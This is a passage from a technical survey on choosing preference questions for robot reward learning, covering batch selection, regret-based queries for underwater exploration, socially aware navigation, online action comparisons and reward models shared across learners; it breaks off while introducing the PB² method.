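Biyik and colleagues compared the batch methods on five simulated tasks, including a Fetch robot arm reaching for a block, a car in traffic and a machine that tosses an object into a basket. For each task they generated 100 random reward functions and simulated a supervisor who never made mistakes. Each run had 60 questions, or 90 for the spacecraft-landing task, which has more features. They scored each method by the cosine similarity between the true and estimated weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

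The DPP method beat all the others on every task except the spacecraft, where successive elimination did best. Taking the ten highest scores was the worst method overall. The DPP also beat an approximate search for the best joint batch given the same computing time.

In the user study, ten people aged 18 to 53 each answered 150 questions about driving and 150 about tossing. The questions came from successive elimination with volume removal, so the study did not test the DPP or information gain. Judging by eye, the researchers found that about 70 answers were enough for the car to drive sensibly and about 100 were enough for the tossing task. At 5 seconds per answer, that is about 6 and 8 minutes. These counts are far below PEBBLE's, mainly because both tasks had only four weights to learn and an engineer had already chosen the four features.

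The study also shows that people can share a batch when they want similar behavior. Most participants wanted similar driving, though one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another accepted some collisions as near misses. In the tossing task, where people could pick either basket, three preferred the near one and most of the others preferred the far one. If these ten people had divided a single batch, their answers would have trained the robot towards a compromise between the two baskets.

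### Ignoring differences that do not affect behaviour

Information gain treats uncertainty about every weight as equally important. If a kitchen robot's reward includes a weight for distance from the stove, the algorithm will choose comparisons that test that weight even if the robot will work in a room without a stove. Many sets of weights can also lead to the same behaviour, and answers that distinguish between them take up supervisors' time without improving what the robot does.

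In 2024, Ellis and colleagues replaced the reduction in uncertainty with a measure $f(R_w,R_{w'})$ of how similarly two rewards behave. For a measure that is 0 when they behave identically and negative otherwise, the algorithm picks the comparison with the highest value of

$$\sum_{q}\frac{\mathbb E_{w,w'}\big[P(q\mid R_w)\,P(q\mid R_{w'})\,f(R_w,R_{w'})\big]}{\mathbb E_{w''}\big[P(q\mid R_{w''})\big]}$$

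where $q$ runs over the possible answers. The formula gives the expected similarity of two rewards drawn from the updated belief. It needs samples only from the current belief, so the algorithm doesn't have to recompute the belief for every possible question and answer.

In the two-reward example, let $f$ be $-1$ when the rewards differ and 0 when they match. Comparison A scores $-0.18$ because, after its answer, there is an 18% chance that two draws from the belief will differ. Comparison B scores $-0.5$, the same as asking nothing. If both rewards would make the robot behave identically, $f$ is always 0 and neither comparison is worth a supervisor's time, although A still has an information gain of 0.53 bits.

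Ellis and colleagues tried several versions of $f$. One checks whether two rewards predict the same answers to a set of comparisons, and another checks whether they rank trajectories alike. The test trajectories can come from the place where the robot will work. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient. The questions showed a Sawyer arm, but the reward was for a Jaco arm. Over 100 runs, every version of the new criterion produced a better reward for the Jaco than information gain did. The experiments also included an artificial task and judgements of writing quality. Across all of them, the advantage in transferring to a new domain reached 85%.

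All the answers came from a program that agreed with the true reward about 95% of the time. The criterion also requires someone to know in advance how the robot will be used. If the kitchen robot later moves to a room with a stove, its owner will have to answer the questions the algorithm skipped. A regret-based rule developed for finding the best trajectory serves a similar purpose, but it requires an optimal trajectory for each reward it considers.

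### Guarantees from experimental design

The methods so far mostly choose which existing trajectories to compare. A robot that is still learning to move also has to produce behaviour worth comparing. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address both problems and prove a bound on how badly the robot can perform while it learns.

The algorithm fits reward weights to the labels so far, draws a random set of weights from the region around that estimate, and trains a policy for those weights. When the estimate is more uncertain, the draws vary more, and so does the robot's behaviour. The algorithm pairs trajectories from each new policy with those from a reference policy, and stores the pairs without showing them to anyone.

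To decide which pairs to show, it uses D-optimal design, a method from the statistics of planning experiments. With $x$ as the feature difference of a pair, the algorithm tracks the matrix

$$V=\lambda I+\sum_x xx^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ a positive constant. The larger the determinant of $V$, the smaller the region in which the true weights probably lie. Adding a pair multiplies the determinant by $1+x^\top V^{-1}x$, which is largest for feature differences that earlier questions have covered least. With two features and $\lambda=1$, one question about the first feature gives a determinant of 2. A second question about the same feature would raise it to 3, and a question about the other feature would raise it to 4.

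The algorithm stores pairs until asking about all of them would increase the determinant by a set factor. It then adds questions to a batch until the determinant reaches the value that asking about every stored pair would give, and sends the batch to the supervisors. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds $T$, so supervisors can answer in a few large sessions instead of waiting beside the robot.

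The proof bounds regret, the total return lost over $T$ rounds compared with the best policy. With $d$ features, the bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on average loss per round therefore shrinks as training continues, and halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

The factor $\kappa$ reflects a weakness of the design. The matrix $V$ measures only how much the trajectories differed, so a pair can look valuable even if everyone would give the same answer. If some answers are 99% predictable, $\kappa$ is at least 101, and the bound is about ten times larger than with $\kappa=1$.

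The theory doesn't guarantee fewer labels. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that, in the worst case, any method with regret of this order needs a number of questions proportional to $T$. The evidence for needing fewer labels comes from an experiment on balancing a pole on a cart, with a simulated teacher. The version with D-optimal design reached the highest return and used significantly fewer labels than the two versions without it. A cart and pole is about the simplest task in robotics, and the researchers call for tests on harder tasks with real people.

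### Using what earlier teaching left out

A robot can also start with a better belief about the reward. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues prove that it is most efficient for a person to demonstrate the task first and answer comparison questions afterwards. The demonstrations give the robot a rough idea of the reward, and the questions fill in the details. But people can't attend to everything while demonstrating a task. Someone guiding a robot arm that holds a coffee cup may keep the cup upright but forget how close it passes to a colleague. The robot can then be confident in a wrong belief about how much that distance matters, and it uses the first few comparisons to correct the mistake.

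Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, try to avoid that correction. They start from a method that sorts features into those the person taught well, those the person neglected and those that don't matter for the task. Their algorithm then edits the belief to keep what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught features, discard what they seemed to show about the neglected ones, and set the weights of irrelevant ones close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so ordinary information gain selects questions about them. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about.

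They tested this with a simulated seven-jointed arm carrying a utensil near a stove or a coffee cup near a laptop. The baseline was information gain with the unedited belief. Over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the edited belief led to 13.0% more reward after 5 questions and 11.3% more after 10. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after 4 questions in one stove configuration, so it shouldn't be taken as typical.

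Another baseline may be a more important comparison. It kept the unedited belief but chose questions to learn about the neglected features, and it also did worse than the edited belief. In these scenes, correcting the robot's starting assumptions helped more than changing the rule for picking questions.

Twelve people then answered ten questions about the coffee scene for each of two tasks under each of four conditions. Both the edited belief and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward ($p<0.001$ for each), and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants found questions with explanations easier and less tiring to answer, but did not clearly prefer them overall. Some disliked having to concentrate on one feature when they wanted to balance several.

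The simulations support that complaint. With one neglected feature, explanations helped at first and then made the learned reward worse, because people who attend only to the distance from a colleague give no information about how to weigh that distance against keeping the cup upright. The user study also favored the method, because the researchers gave the algorithm the correct list of neglected features and told participants which objectives to pursue instead of letting them use their own preferences.

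### Is careful choice better than random choice?

Hejna and Sadigh object that active selection barely beats random choice in practice, and that the two options in the pairs with the highest disagreement can look the same to a person. Their criticism deserves some weight because Sadigh helped found this line of research.

Selecting questions carefully has had mixed results for neural reward models, as PEBBLE, B-Pref and the 2017 experiments show. It has done better for rewards with only a few weights. In Bıyık and Sadigh's simplest test, all of their batch methods needed fewer questions than random choice to reach the same accuracy. In the 2024 experiments, averaged over 100 runs, the DPP method clearly beat random choice within the first four minutes of learning, because many random questions were redundant.

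These findings are compatible because the reward models differ in size. With four to six weights, 1,000 samples describe the belief well, and the calculated information gain is close to the real one. A neural network has thousands of parameters, and an ensemble of three networks gives only a very crude estimate of the uncertainty that remains after labeling. Ellis and colleagues leave extending their criterion to deep networks for future work. The arm tasks that needed up to 50,000 labels used neural reward models, so the methods with the best evidence do not yet apply where the shortage of labels is worst.

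Even careful selection can fail if the optimiser gets stuck on bad pairs, which is apparently why choosing questions one at a time performed poorly on the spacecraft and tossing tasks. One-at-a-time selection is also slow. During the 36 seconds that the fastest search took, a supervisor could have answered seven random questions. Batching removes most of this disadvantage.

The second half of the objection is correct about volume removal. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) acknowledge in *APReL*, a software library that collects these methods, that volume removal often produces pairs of very similar trajectories. One remedy they give is information gain, which scores such pairs near zero. The other is to let people answer "about equal" and to learn from that answer too, which made learning more efficient.

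Both remedies rely on the algorithm's model of how people answer, which depends on differences in predicted reward, not on what a person can see. Suppose two reward networks disagree strongly about a pair of clips in which the gripper's position differs by a millimetre. The algorithm assigns this pair 0.53 bits, the same as comparison A, but the clips look identical to the supervisor, who guesses. The answer carries no information, so the update does harm by raising the probability of one reward to 0.9. An "about equal" button would help here if the supervisor used it. Merker and colleagues' explanations would help if the difference were visible but easy to overlook.

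Neither the 2024 user study nor Merker and colleagues' study included a group that answered randomly chosen questions. Both show that people can answer selected questions well enough for a robot to learn from the answers, but they don't show how much selection reduced the number of answers needed.

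## Asking an operator for guidance in robot navigation

A moving robot may need an operator's answer before it reaches a fork in its route. A late answer can still improve the reward model, but the robot will already have chosen a direction without it. The methods described so far for choosing questions mostly do not account for this deadline, because a robot can wait for an answer during training.

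### An underwater robot with a slow link

Radio barely works under water, so robots there usually communicate by sound. *Streaming Scene Maps for Co-Robotic Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Girdhar, Cai and colleagues, 2019) describes an acoustic link that peaks at about 10 kilobits per second over 1 km. At that speed, a 100-kilobyte photograph (an assumed size) takes 80 seconds to send. The link could carry at most 45 photographs an hour, while an operator who needs 5 seconds for each could label 720, so the link would limit feedback even if the operator had nothing else to do.

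In *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments*, Jamieson, How and Girdhar (2020) have the robot send a single image, which the operator labels as interesting or not, instead of asking for a pairwise comparison. One image takes much less time to send than two video clips would. However, the operator has to judge every image by the same standard, which people find harder than choosing between two things. Jamieson and colleagues also assume that this standard never changes, though an operator who has seen forty sand flats may well lose interest in them.

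The robot tries to collect as many interesting images as it can before the mission ends, and it earns nothing more for revisiting a place. Jamieson and colleagues treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for an agent that must act without seeing everything that matters. The robot knows where it has been and what it has photographed, but it doesn't know which photographs the operator would find interesting, except for the few it has sent. At every step it chooses where to move, and whenever the link is free it also chooses which image to send. It keeps moving while it waits for the answer.

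To plan a route, the robot has to predict what it will photograph along the way and whether the images will interest the operator. It describes each image as a mixture of a few terrain types, such as 70% sand and 30% coral. Neighbouring patches of seabed tend to look alike, so the robot can estimate the mixture in places it has not visited. A simple reward model (logistic regression) turns the mixture into a probability that the operator will be interested. Because the model has few inputs, it can learn from a small number of labels.

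### Asking only what could change the route

The robot could send the image whose label would teach the reward model most, which is roughly what information gain does. Jamieson and colleagues propose a different rule, which favours the image whose label would improve the robot's route most. Let $D$ be the labels so far and $D'$ the same labels plus an answer $y$ about image $z$. If $\tau_D$ is the best route according to the labels $D$, and $R(\tau;D')$ is the predicted reward of a route after the extra answer, then the score of the image is

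$$h(z)=\mathbb E_{y}\big[R(\tau_{D'};D')-R(\tau_{D};D')\big]$$

The difference inside the brackets is the regret, the reward the robot would lose by keeping its current plan. To compute the score, the robot assumes the operator answered "no", refits the reward model, plans again and measures how much better the new route is than the old one. It does the same for "yes", then averages the two results, weighting each by its current estimate of how likely that answer is.

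Suppose the robot plans to follow a reef with a predicted reward of 10 instead of visiting a field of rubble with a predicted reward of 8. The robot has one photograph of rubble and estimates a 40% chance that the operator would find it interesting. A "yes" would raise the prediction for the rubble field to 17, so the robot would change course and expect to gain 7. A "no" would lower the prediction to 2, so the robot would stay on the reef and gain nothing. The photograph's score is the expected gain, $0.4\times7=2.8$.

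A second photograph shows mud that the robot passed an hour ago. There is no mud on any route the robot is considering, so neither answer would change the plan, and the photograph scores 0. A rule that picks the most uncertain image would send this one, because the chance of a "yes" is 50%. Like Ellis and colleagues' criterion, the regret rule ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect behaviour, but it measures the effect on behaviour using the routes available at that moment.

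### When the regret rule helps

Jamieson and colleagues ran 69,120 simulated missions. Half of the test used 30 artificial maps of 100 by 100 cells. The other half used one map, which experts had annotated from a photograph of a Hawaiian coral reef, with 30 different sets of interests. In each mission, the robot started in the middle of the map with no labels and took 300 steps of one cell each. The researchers varied how many steps an answer took to arrive and compared four ways of picking images: by regret, by information gain, at random and at regular intervals.

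The regret rule collected at least as much reward as the other three rules at every link speed, and 17% more per mission than the next-best rule at the most favourable speed. Its advantage shrank on the fastest links, because the operator labels almost every image whichever rule is used, and on the slowest, because the mission ends before the robot has learned much under any rule.

The rule also scores an answer as though it would arrive immediately, which may partly explain why it helps less on a slow link. The simulated robot compared routes of 25 steps. If an answer takes longer than that, the robot has already left the stretch of seabed that prompted the question, and the label helps only if the robot reaches similar terrain later.

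Most of the benefit came from simply having an operator and a flexible route. Robots that adapted their routes collected up to 29.7% more reward than robots on preplanned sweeps when the link was very slow, and up to 230% more when it was fast. The sweeps were a weak baseline, though, because a 300-step sweep covers at most 3% of a map with 10,000 cells.

The regret rule learned a less accurate map of the operator's interests than information gain did. This makes sense because the rule asks only about terrain the robot is about to visit, which is the right choice for a single dive. If other robots will use the same reward model elsewhere, the labels that information gain collects might be more useful, but the simulations did not test this.

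The simulations also made the task easier for every rule than it would be in practice. The robot moved without error, and a program gave the operator's answers. The robot perceived the exact terrain mixture at each point, whereas a real robot has to work out the terrain from murky photographs.

### Later work on the same reefs

The regret rule is short-sighted in another way. It counts only the effect of a single answer, so an image scores zero if changing the robot's plan would take two. Jamieson (2024), in *Enabling Human-Multi-Robot Collaborative Visual Exploration in Underwater Environments*, replaces it with a risk-based rule designed to avoid this underestimate. Several robots send images to one supervisor and match their terrain categories with one another, which should let a label on one robot's image inform the others. In tests with simulated robots on real reef maps with real targets,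 the full system, which also has a new reward model and planner, found 25% to 75% more targets than baseline surveys. The tests don't show how much of that improvement came from the new rule.

*Autonomous Search for Sparsely Distributed Visual Phenomena through Environmental Context Modeling* (Chen, Manderson and colleagues, 2026), more recent work from the same research group, describes a method that needs no questions during the mission. An operator steers the vehicle until a coral of the right species comes into view, then clicks on a few patches of that one image. The vehicle then searches alone, looking for both the coral and the kind of seabed that surrounded it, because the coral alone is too rare to guide the search. In tests that replayed real photographs from two reef sites in the US Virgin Islands, the vehicle found 75% of the sea fans at one site in about half the time a complete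 sweep would take.

This approach needs very little feedback, but the operator must know in advance what to look for, and the link must be good enough for steering at the start. If the vehicle comes across something unexpected, it cannot find out whether anyone is interested.

### Learning to move among people

A robot in a shopping mall has a much better link, but nobody has a good formula for making pedestrians comfortable. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Wang, Wang and Min, 2022) quotes a hand-written reward that several earlier methods used. The robot gets 1 for reaching its goal, loses 0.25 for a collision, and receives a small penalty when it comes within 0.2 m of someone. This formula doesn't discourage a robot from repeatedly spinning around or stopping abruptly in front of a person, as long as it stays at least 0.2 m away.

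Wang and colleagues believed theirs was the first work to apply active preference learning to this problem. Their method, FAPL, closely follows PEBBLE. Its main addition is 500 demonstrations, which the researchers recorded by steering a simulated robot with a keyboard. FAPL puts these in the same pool as the robot's own attempts and doesn't assume they are correct, so raters can prefer a good demonstration or reject a clumsy one.

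Ten students and professionals in robotics supplied 1,500 comparisons for FAPL and another 1,500 for a version without the exploration and demonstrations. FAPL used fewer comparisons than PEBBLE needed for any of its arm tasks, but each FAPL segment showed about 15 seconds of movement. At normal speed, watching 1,500 pairs takes 6.3 hours if the two clips play side by side and 12.5 hours if they play in turn. The label count also excludes the time spent recording demonstrations, which was more than 4 hours if each took 30 seconds.

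The table shows the share of time the robot spent within 0.3 m of a pedestrian in simulation, and how long it took to reach its goal in the most crowded setting. CADRL, SARL and RGL are earlier methods trained on the hand-written reward.

| Method | Too close, 5 people | Too close, 10 people | Too close, 15 people | Time to goal, 15 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAPL | 1.8% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 34.1 s |
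| FAPL without exploration and demonstrations | 2.9% | 4.3% | 6.1% | 31.9 s |
| SARL | 13.7% | 17.2% | 25.1% | 38.7 s |
| CADRL | 20.3% | 25.8% | 43.5% | 41.3 s |
| RGL | 28.8% | 35.4% | 47.4% | 32.7 s |

The gap between the top two rows and the rest is large, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The hand-written reward penalised the earlier methods only within 0.2 m of a person, while the test counted everything within 0.3 m. A robot that learned to pass people at 0.25 m avoided the penalty in training but still scored badly. The top two rows don't have this problem. Their results suggest that exploration and demonstrations together helped the robot learn more from the same labels, but don't show which of the two helped.

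### What pedestrians noticed

Wang and colleagues also tested a real robot in a room with people. Ten participants with an average age of 22 walked across an open space of about 23 by 16 m while the robot crossed it too. Two groups of five each met the robot in three scenarios under each of three controllers (FAPL, the reduced version and SARL), for a total of 18 tests. After each test, the participants rated the robot for comfort and naturalness from 1 to 5, without knowing which controller had been running.

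People who spent more than 2 seconds within 0.6 m of the robot rated FAPL clearly higher on both. Those who stayed farther away gave all three controllers similar, middling scores for comfort, presumably because they had little basis for judging it. In interviews, one participant liked that FAPL turned aside early to leave room. Another said the other two controllers' sudden stops were annoying and a little unnerving.

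Some of those stops may have come from a safety rule that halted the physical robot whenever a controller commanded a turn of more than 90 degrees. A controller prone to sharp turns would have triggered the rule often. The complaint is still useful because it concerns something that the distance measure in the simulations would not have captured.

### Letting written rules answer the comparisons

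Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, replace the raters with a program that compares two short segments of robot movement, using criteria in a fixed order of importance. If the robot hits someone in only one segment, the program prefers the other, with a label of 0.9 to 0.1. Otherwise it prefers the segment in which the robot got closer to its goal, with a label of about 0.7 to 0.3. It then adjusts that label by at most 0.1, depending on how much of each segment the robot spent dangerously close to a pedestrian.

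The program produced 2,000 labels this way. At 5 seconds each, they would have taken a person almost 3 hours.

The table gives the percentage of 500 simulated trips in which the robot reached its goal. Each policy learned from the same stored data, using one of three standard offline algorithms, which train without any new practice.

| Training algorithm | Hand-written reward | Human-labelled reward | SPLC |
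|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 93.4 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| CQL | 36.4 | 82.6 | 95.4 |
| TD3BC | 82.4 | 62.2 | 90.6 |

With IQL, SPLC's lead over the hand-written reward is only 6 trips out of 500, which could easily be chance. SPLC's main strength is that it did well with all three algorithms, while each of the other rewards did badly with at least one.

These scores measure success, collisions, timeouts and travel time, so they don't show that SPLC is better at pleasing people. The rules reward avoiding collisions and making progress, so if the human raters cared about other things, the test put their reward at a disadvantage. The same may have happened to the crowd in Metcalf and colleagues' study. The simulated pedestrians were six moving discs that followed a standard collision-avoidance formula. The researchers also report a demonstration in which a physical TurtleBot4 reached its goal past five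 people without touching anyone, but they report no ratings from those people.

The rules also favour progress over comfort, even when the difference in progress is small. In one collision-free segment, the robot might advance 1 m while staying dangerously close to someone the whole time. In another, it might advance 0.99 m and stay clear of everybody. SPLC still labels the first as better. Its adjustment for risk follows a curve that reaches at most 0.076 here, so the label falls from 0.7 to 0.62, which is not enough to reverse the preference. Over many pairs, the softer labels do teach the reward model to give less reward for being close to people, but a person standing next to the robot would probably have preferred the second segment.

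The rules don't cover sudden stops and abrupt turns, which were what Wang and colleagues' participants complained about. Adding them would return the designer to listing everything that matters and deciding how much, the job that comparisons were supposed to replace. Neither group tried the more promising option of having the program label pairs with a collision, where nearly everyone would agree, and saving human labels for the rest.

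### Asking about the next action

In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) return to comparisons, but ask for them while the robot is working. The person compares two actions the robot could take next, rather than two clips. For example, when a car is stuck behind slower traffic, the person might choose between braking and changing lanes to overtake.

Before deployment, the robot learns how to act under many different rewards, each representing one possible set of preferences. For each of these it has a function $Q(s,a;\omega)$, which estimates the total future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ if the person's preferences are $\omega$. It also keeps a belief about which $\omega$ is correct, and updates it after each answer with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula. The value of asking is the improvement the robot expects in its next decision:

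$$\text{EVOI}=\sum_i P(i)\,\max_a \mathbb E_{\omega\mid i}\big[Q(s,a;\omega)\big]-\max_a\mathbb E_{\omega}\big[Q(s,a;\omega)\big]$$

Here $i$ indexes the two possible answers, and EVOI is the expected value of information. The equation printed in the paper takes the maximum separately for each $\omega$ before averaging, which would make the value of every question zero, so the version above follows the paper's description in words.

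Suppose the car's owner is equally likely to be impatient or cautious. For an impatient owner, overtaking is worth 10 and braking 4. For a cautious one, overtaking is worth 2 and braking 8. If the car doesn't ask, either action is worth 6 on average. If it asks and the owner answers reliably, it can pick the better action each time, which is worth 9 on average, so the question is worth 3. On an empty road, both owners would want the car to carry on, so the question is worth nothing even though the car is just as unsure about its owner.

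The robot asks a question only if the best one available is worth more than a threshold $c$, which represents the burden of interrupting the operator. Myers and colleagues adjusted $c$ until the robot asked about as many questions as they wanted. They didn't measure how much an interruption bothers people.

Twenty-two people each supervised five simulated drives per method. With the new rule, the car asked 8.24 questions on average, compared with 8.81 when it asked at random times and 10.33 when it asked because it was uncertain. Under the uncertainty rule, an average of 8.51 questions repeated the one just before, while under the new rule none did. Participants also agreed more strongly that the car asked at important moments under the new rule, rating it 5.32 out of 7, compared with 4.23 and 4.00 for the other two. Among people who cared most about speed, the car's average speed was 7.9%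 away from what they wanted with the new rule, compared with 11.3% with random questions and 14.7% with the uncertainty rule.

These small numbers depend on a lot of preparation. The driving experiments used policies trained for 100 different sets of preferences, and asking more questions wouldn't help with a person whose preferences resemble none of them. Actions are also easy to compare in a car, where each one has a name. For a robot arm, an action may be a small movement of the gripper, and Myers and colleagues suggest that people might need a simulator to see what each option would look like. They ran the method on a real Fetch arm that pushed a cup to a chosen spot, but a program rather than a person answered its questions.

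### Why one person can't serve several such robots at once

Myers and colleagues list their method's assumption of an immediate answer as a limitation. The assumption may be close enough to true with one robot and one attentive person, but it fails as soon as two robots ask at once. If three cars send a question at the same moment and each answer takes 5 seconds, the third car waits 15 seconds, during which it travels 375 metres at 25 metres per second. By then it has already braked or overtaken. The answer still tells the car something about its owner, but it has lost most of the value that justified the interruption.

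Some robots can wait for help more easily than others. An arm can hold a cup still for 15 seconds, and Jamieson and colleagues' explorer keeps photographing the reef while it waits, but a car in fast traffic can't stop and wait. Robots that share a supervisor may also need help at the same time, for instance when a fleet of delivery robots meets the same crowd.

Each robot compares the value of its own question with a fixed threshold $c$, as if the supervisor were always available. When other robots are waiting, a question also delays them, so robots that share a supervisor should ask less often when the queue is long. Deciding which robot to serve first is a separate problem, which comes up again when dividing supervisors among robots.

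Myers and colleagues propose that the car predict several steps ahead and ask early, before it reaches the slower traffic. This would give a busy supervisor more time to answer, but the prediction has to be right. If the traffic clears in the meantime, the supervisor has spent 5 seconds on a decision the car no longer has to make.

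## One reward model for many learners trained at once

A supervisor with several learners to train would save time if every label could train all of them. The most direct way to do this is to put all the labels into one dataset, fit a single reward model to it, and use that model to score every learner. This works when the labels concern something all the learners should do, such as moving smoothly, but fails when they concern a goal that only some of the learners have, such as opening a door.

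### Two robots and one door

Suppose robot A has to open a door and robot B has to close it. The reward model has one weight, $w$, and predicts a return of $wx$, where $x$ is 1 if the door swings open during the clip and $-1$ if it swings shut. For each robot, supervisors compare an opening clip with a closing clip 100 times. They make a mistake 10% of the time, so the opening clip wins 90 of robot A's comparisons and 10 of robot B's.

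Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the clip of the door opening wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-2w})$, where $w$ is the learned weight. Robot A's labels alone give a weight of 1.10, and robot B's alone give $-1.10$, so with separate reward models each robot learns its task. If the two sets are pooled, with 100 labels from each robot, the opening clip wins 100 of 200 comparisons and the best-fitting weight is 0. Neither robot gets any reward for moving the door, and more labels in the same proportions won't change that. If robot A has 150 labels and robot B has 50, the opening clip wins 140 of 200 and the weight is 0.42. Both robots then learn to open the door, even though robot B's task is to close it.

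Now suppose the supervisors also compare smooth movements with jerky ones, and prefer the smooth ones 90% of the time for both robots. These labels agree, so 100 from each robot are as good as 200 from either. The robots can share this part of the reward while each keeps its own reward for the door:

$$r_i(s,a)=g_i(s,a)+h(s,a)$$

Here $g_i$ is the goal of learner $i$ and $h$ is the part that all the learners share. Pooling is sound if the labels are about $h$. This condition would fail if two owners disagreed about what counts as smooth, even if their robots had the same task.

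The robots can also share a reward model for the goals if the model takes the goal as an input. Let $g$ be 1 for robot A and $-1$ for robot B, and let the predicted return be $wgx$. Then 180 of the 200 door labels agree, and the pooled weight is 1.10. Sharing is easy here because opening and closing are opposites. With unrelated goals, a model that received only a code number for each robot would still have to learn each goal mostly from that robot's labels.

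### Human-like hands in 20 tasks

In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) used comparisons to learn only the part of the reward that all tasks share. They worked with the Shadow Hand, a five-fingered robot hand, in 20 simulated tasks such as opening a bottle and catching an object. Most tasks used two hands. Each task already had a hand-written reward, but policies trained on it often twisted or overstretched the fingers. The researchers wanted one reward model that would make the hands move more like human hands in every task.

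For each task, the researchers trained ten policies, with an extra term that encouraged them to act differently from one another. Five labelers then watched two attempts at the same task side by side and chose the more human-like one, or answered "not sure". They answered 4,000 comparisons over four rounds of 1,000, only about 200 to 235 per task. At 10 to 20 seconds each, the comparisons took 11 to 22 hours in total.

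The reward model receives the joint positions of one hand and the commands sent to its joints over eight time steps (about a third of a second). It gets no information about the door, the bottle or the task, so it can hardly learn a goal by accident. The researchers cut each attempt into overlapping eight-step windows and gave every window the label of the whole attempt. This turned 1,000 comparisons into 100,000 to 200,000 training samples, though these contain far fewer independent judgements. If an attempt loses because a finger twists at the end, the windows from its first second are also labelled as losses, even if the hand moved naturally then.

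Each policy then trains on its own task's reward plus the shared one:

$$\tilde r=r_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,c\,r_{\text{HF}}$$

Here $r_{\text{HF}}$ is the reward model's score, between -1 and 1, $c$ is the average size of the task reward, and $\alpha$ sets how much human-likeness matters. With $\alpha=0.2$, the shared part can change the reward by at most 10 in a task whose reward averages 50, and by at most 1 in a task whose reward averages 5. Ding and colleagues also tried training on the shared score alone, with a penalty for departing from the original policy, as is common with language models. The hands scored well for human-likeness but became much worse at the tasks.

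The same five people compared policies with and without the shared reward, in 500 trials per row.

| Tasks | Preferred with shared reward | Preferred original | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks, after round 1 | 25.1% | 22.2% | 52.7% |
| Training tasks, after round 4 | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% |
| Four new tasks, after round 4 | 24.9% | 13.0% | 62.1% |

The paper's headline figure, a 22.3% higher preference probability, is the percentage-point gap between 35.7% and 13.4%. When evaluators gave a clear answer, they preferred the tuned policies 73% of the time. After one round, the gap was only 2.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. The results cover 17 training tasks because the researchers dropped three that the policies couldn't do well enough. The evaluators had also supplied the labels, so the test doesn't show whether other people would find the hands more human-like.

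The improvement came with a drop in average success on the training tasks, from 0.55 to 0.47. Eleven of the 17 tasks got worse and four got better. The largest drop, from 0.98 to 0.40, was in the only one-handed task, but the paper reports a spread of 0.94 for the 0.98, which is impossible for a success rate. Without that task, the average falls from 0.53 to 0.48. Part of the loss may come from judging human-likeness the same way in every task. It is natural for fingers to snap shut when catching a ball but not when picking up an egg, and the reward model can't distinguish the two tasks.

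Writing the shared part of the reward by hand worked worse than learning it. On four tasks, penalties for torque and energy use cut average success from 0.71 to 0.45, compared with 0.69 for the learned reward. The penalties made the fingers stiff, and the hands never opened the bottle.

The four new tasks changed the object or the goal, for example by having the hands catch a pen or place an egg. They needed no new labels, and success barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.47. This is the best evidence that the reward model learned something general, although the new tasks closely resembled the old ones. The researchers also tuned policies for a physical Shadow Hand on a robot arm, which had to uncap a pen and push a cube to a target. These policies moved more smoothly and did better at both tasks than untuned ones, but the paper shows only two trials of each.

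Ding and colleagues didn't compare the shared model with separate models trained on 200 labels each, so their study doesn't show how many labels a shared model saves. The goals also came from hand-written rewards. If supervisors had to teach the goals by comparison too, each task would need its own labels, though possibly fewer if labels from earlier tasks helped.

### Sharing across hands and across goals

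Few researchers have trained dexterous hands this way since. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) discusses the study as one of a few works that use human feedback to train such hands. Newer systems share more than a style of movement for a single robot hand, but most of their information doesn't come from human comparisons.

*DexMani* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shares one model of human movement among four different robot hands. The researchers recorded more than 100,000 frames of people in sensor gloves unscrewing caps and rotating objects, and used them to model how a person's grip changes to keep an object turning. The model outputs a small change to each action, but only the task's own reward trains the policy, so a policy can learn to ignore changes that lower its success. With Ding and colleagues' method, by contrast, a policy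 can gain reward by looking more human even if it succeeds less often. DexMani had the highest success rates of the methods tested, though its average for unscrewing caps with three of the hands was only 43.4%.

Robots with different goals can share Robometer, a reward model that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. It takes a video and a written instruction as input. The researchers created comparisons automatically, for instance by pairing a successful attempt with a failed one or by playing part of a video backwards. They also paired videos of two different tasks, picked one of the two instructions, and labelled the matching video as better. Given videos of a door closing and a door opening, the first is labelled better under "close the door" and the second under "open the door", so the labels don't cancel out as they did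 for robots A and B.

In one test, a real robot arm trained on Robometer's rewards for up to 45 minutes and improved from 20% to 85% success. With an earlier reward model, RoboReward, it reached 55%, partly because that model often gave the maximum score for handling the wrong object. But automatic comparisons work only where the better video is obvious. They can teach a reward model that an instruction calls for a closed door, but not how the owner would like the robot to close it.

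### Three agents with the same goal

Learners that share a goal can pool all their labels, and training several of them can also produce better questions for supervisors. A single agent tends to repeat whatever the reward model already scores highly, so its clips become more alike. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) therefore trains three agents on the same task with one reward model and uses clips from all three in the comparisons.

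One of the agents, the reference agent, simply maximises the learned reward. The other two also earn a bonus for behaving distinctively. A network called the discriminator looks at a state and estimates the probability $q(i\mid s)$ that agent $i$ was the one that visited it. With three agents, the bonus is

$$b_i(s)=\log q(i\mid s)-\log\tfrac13$$

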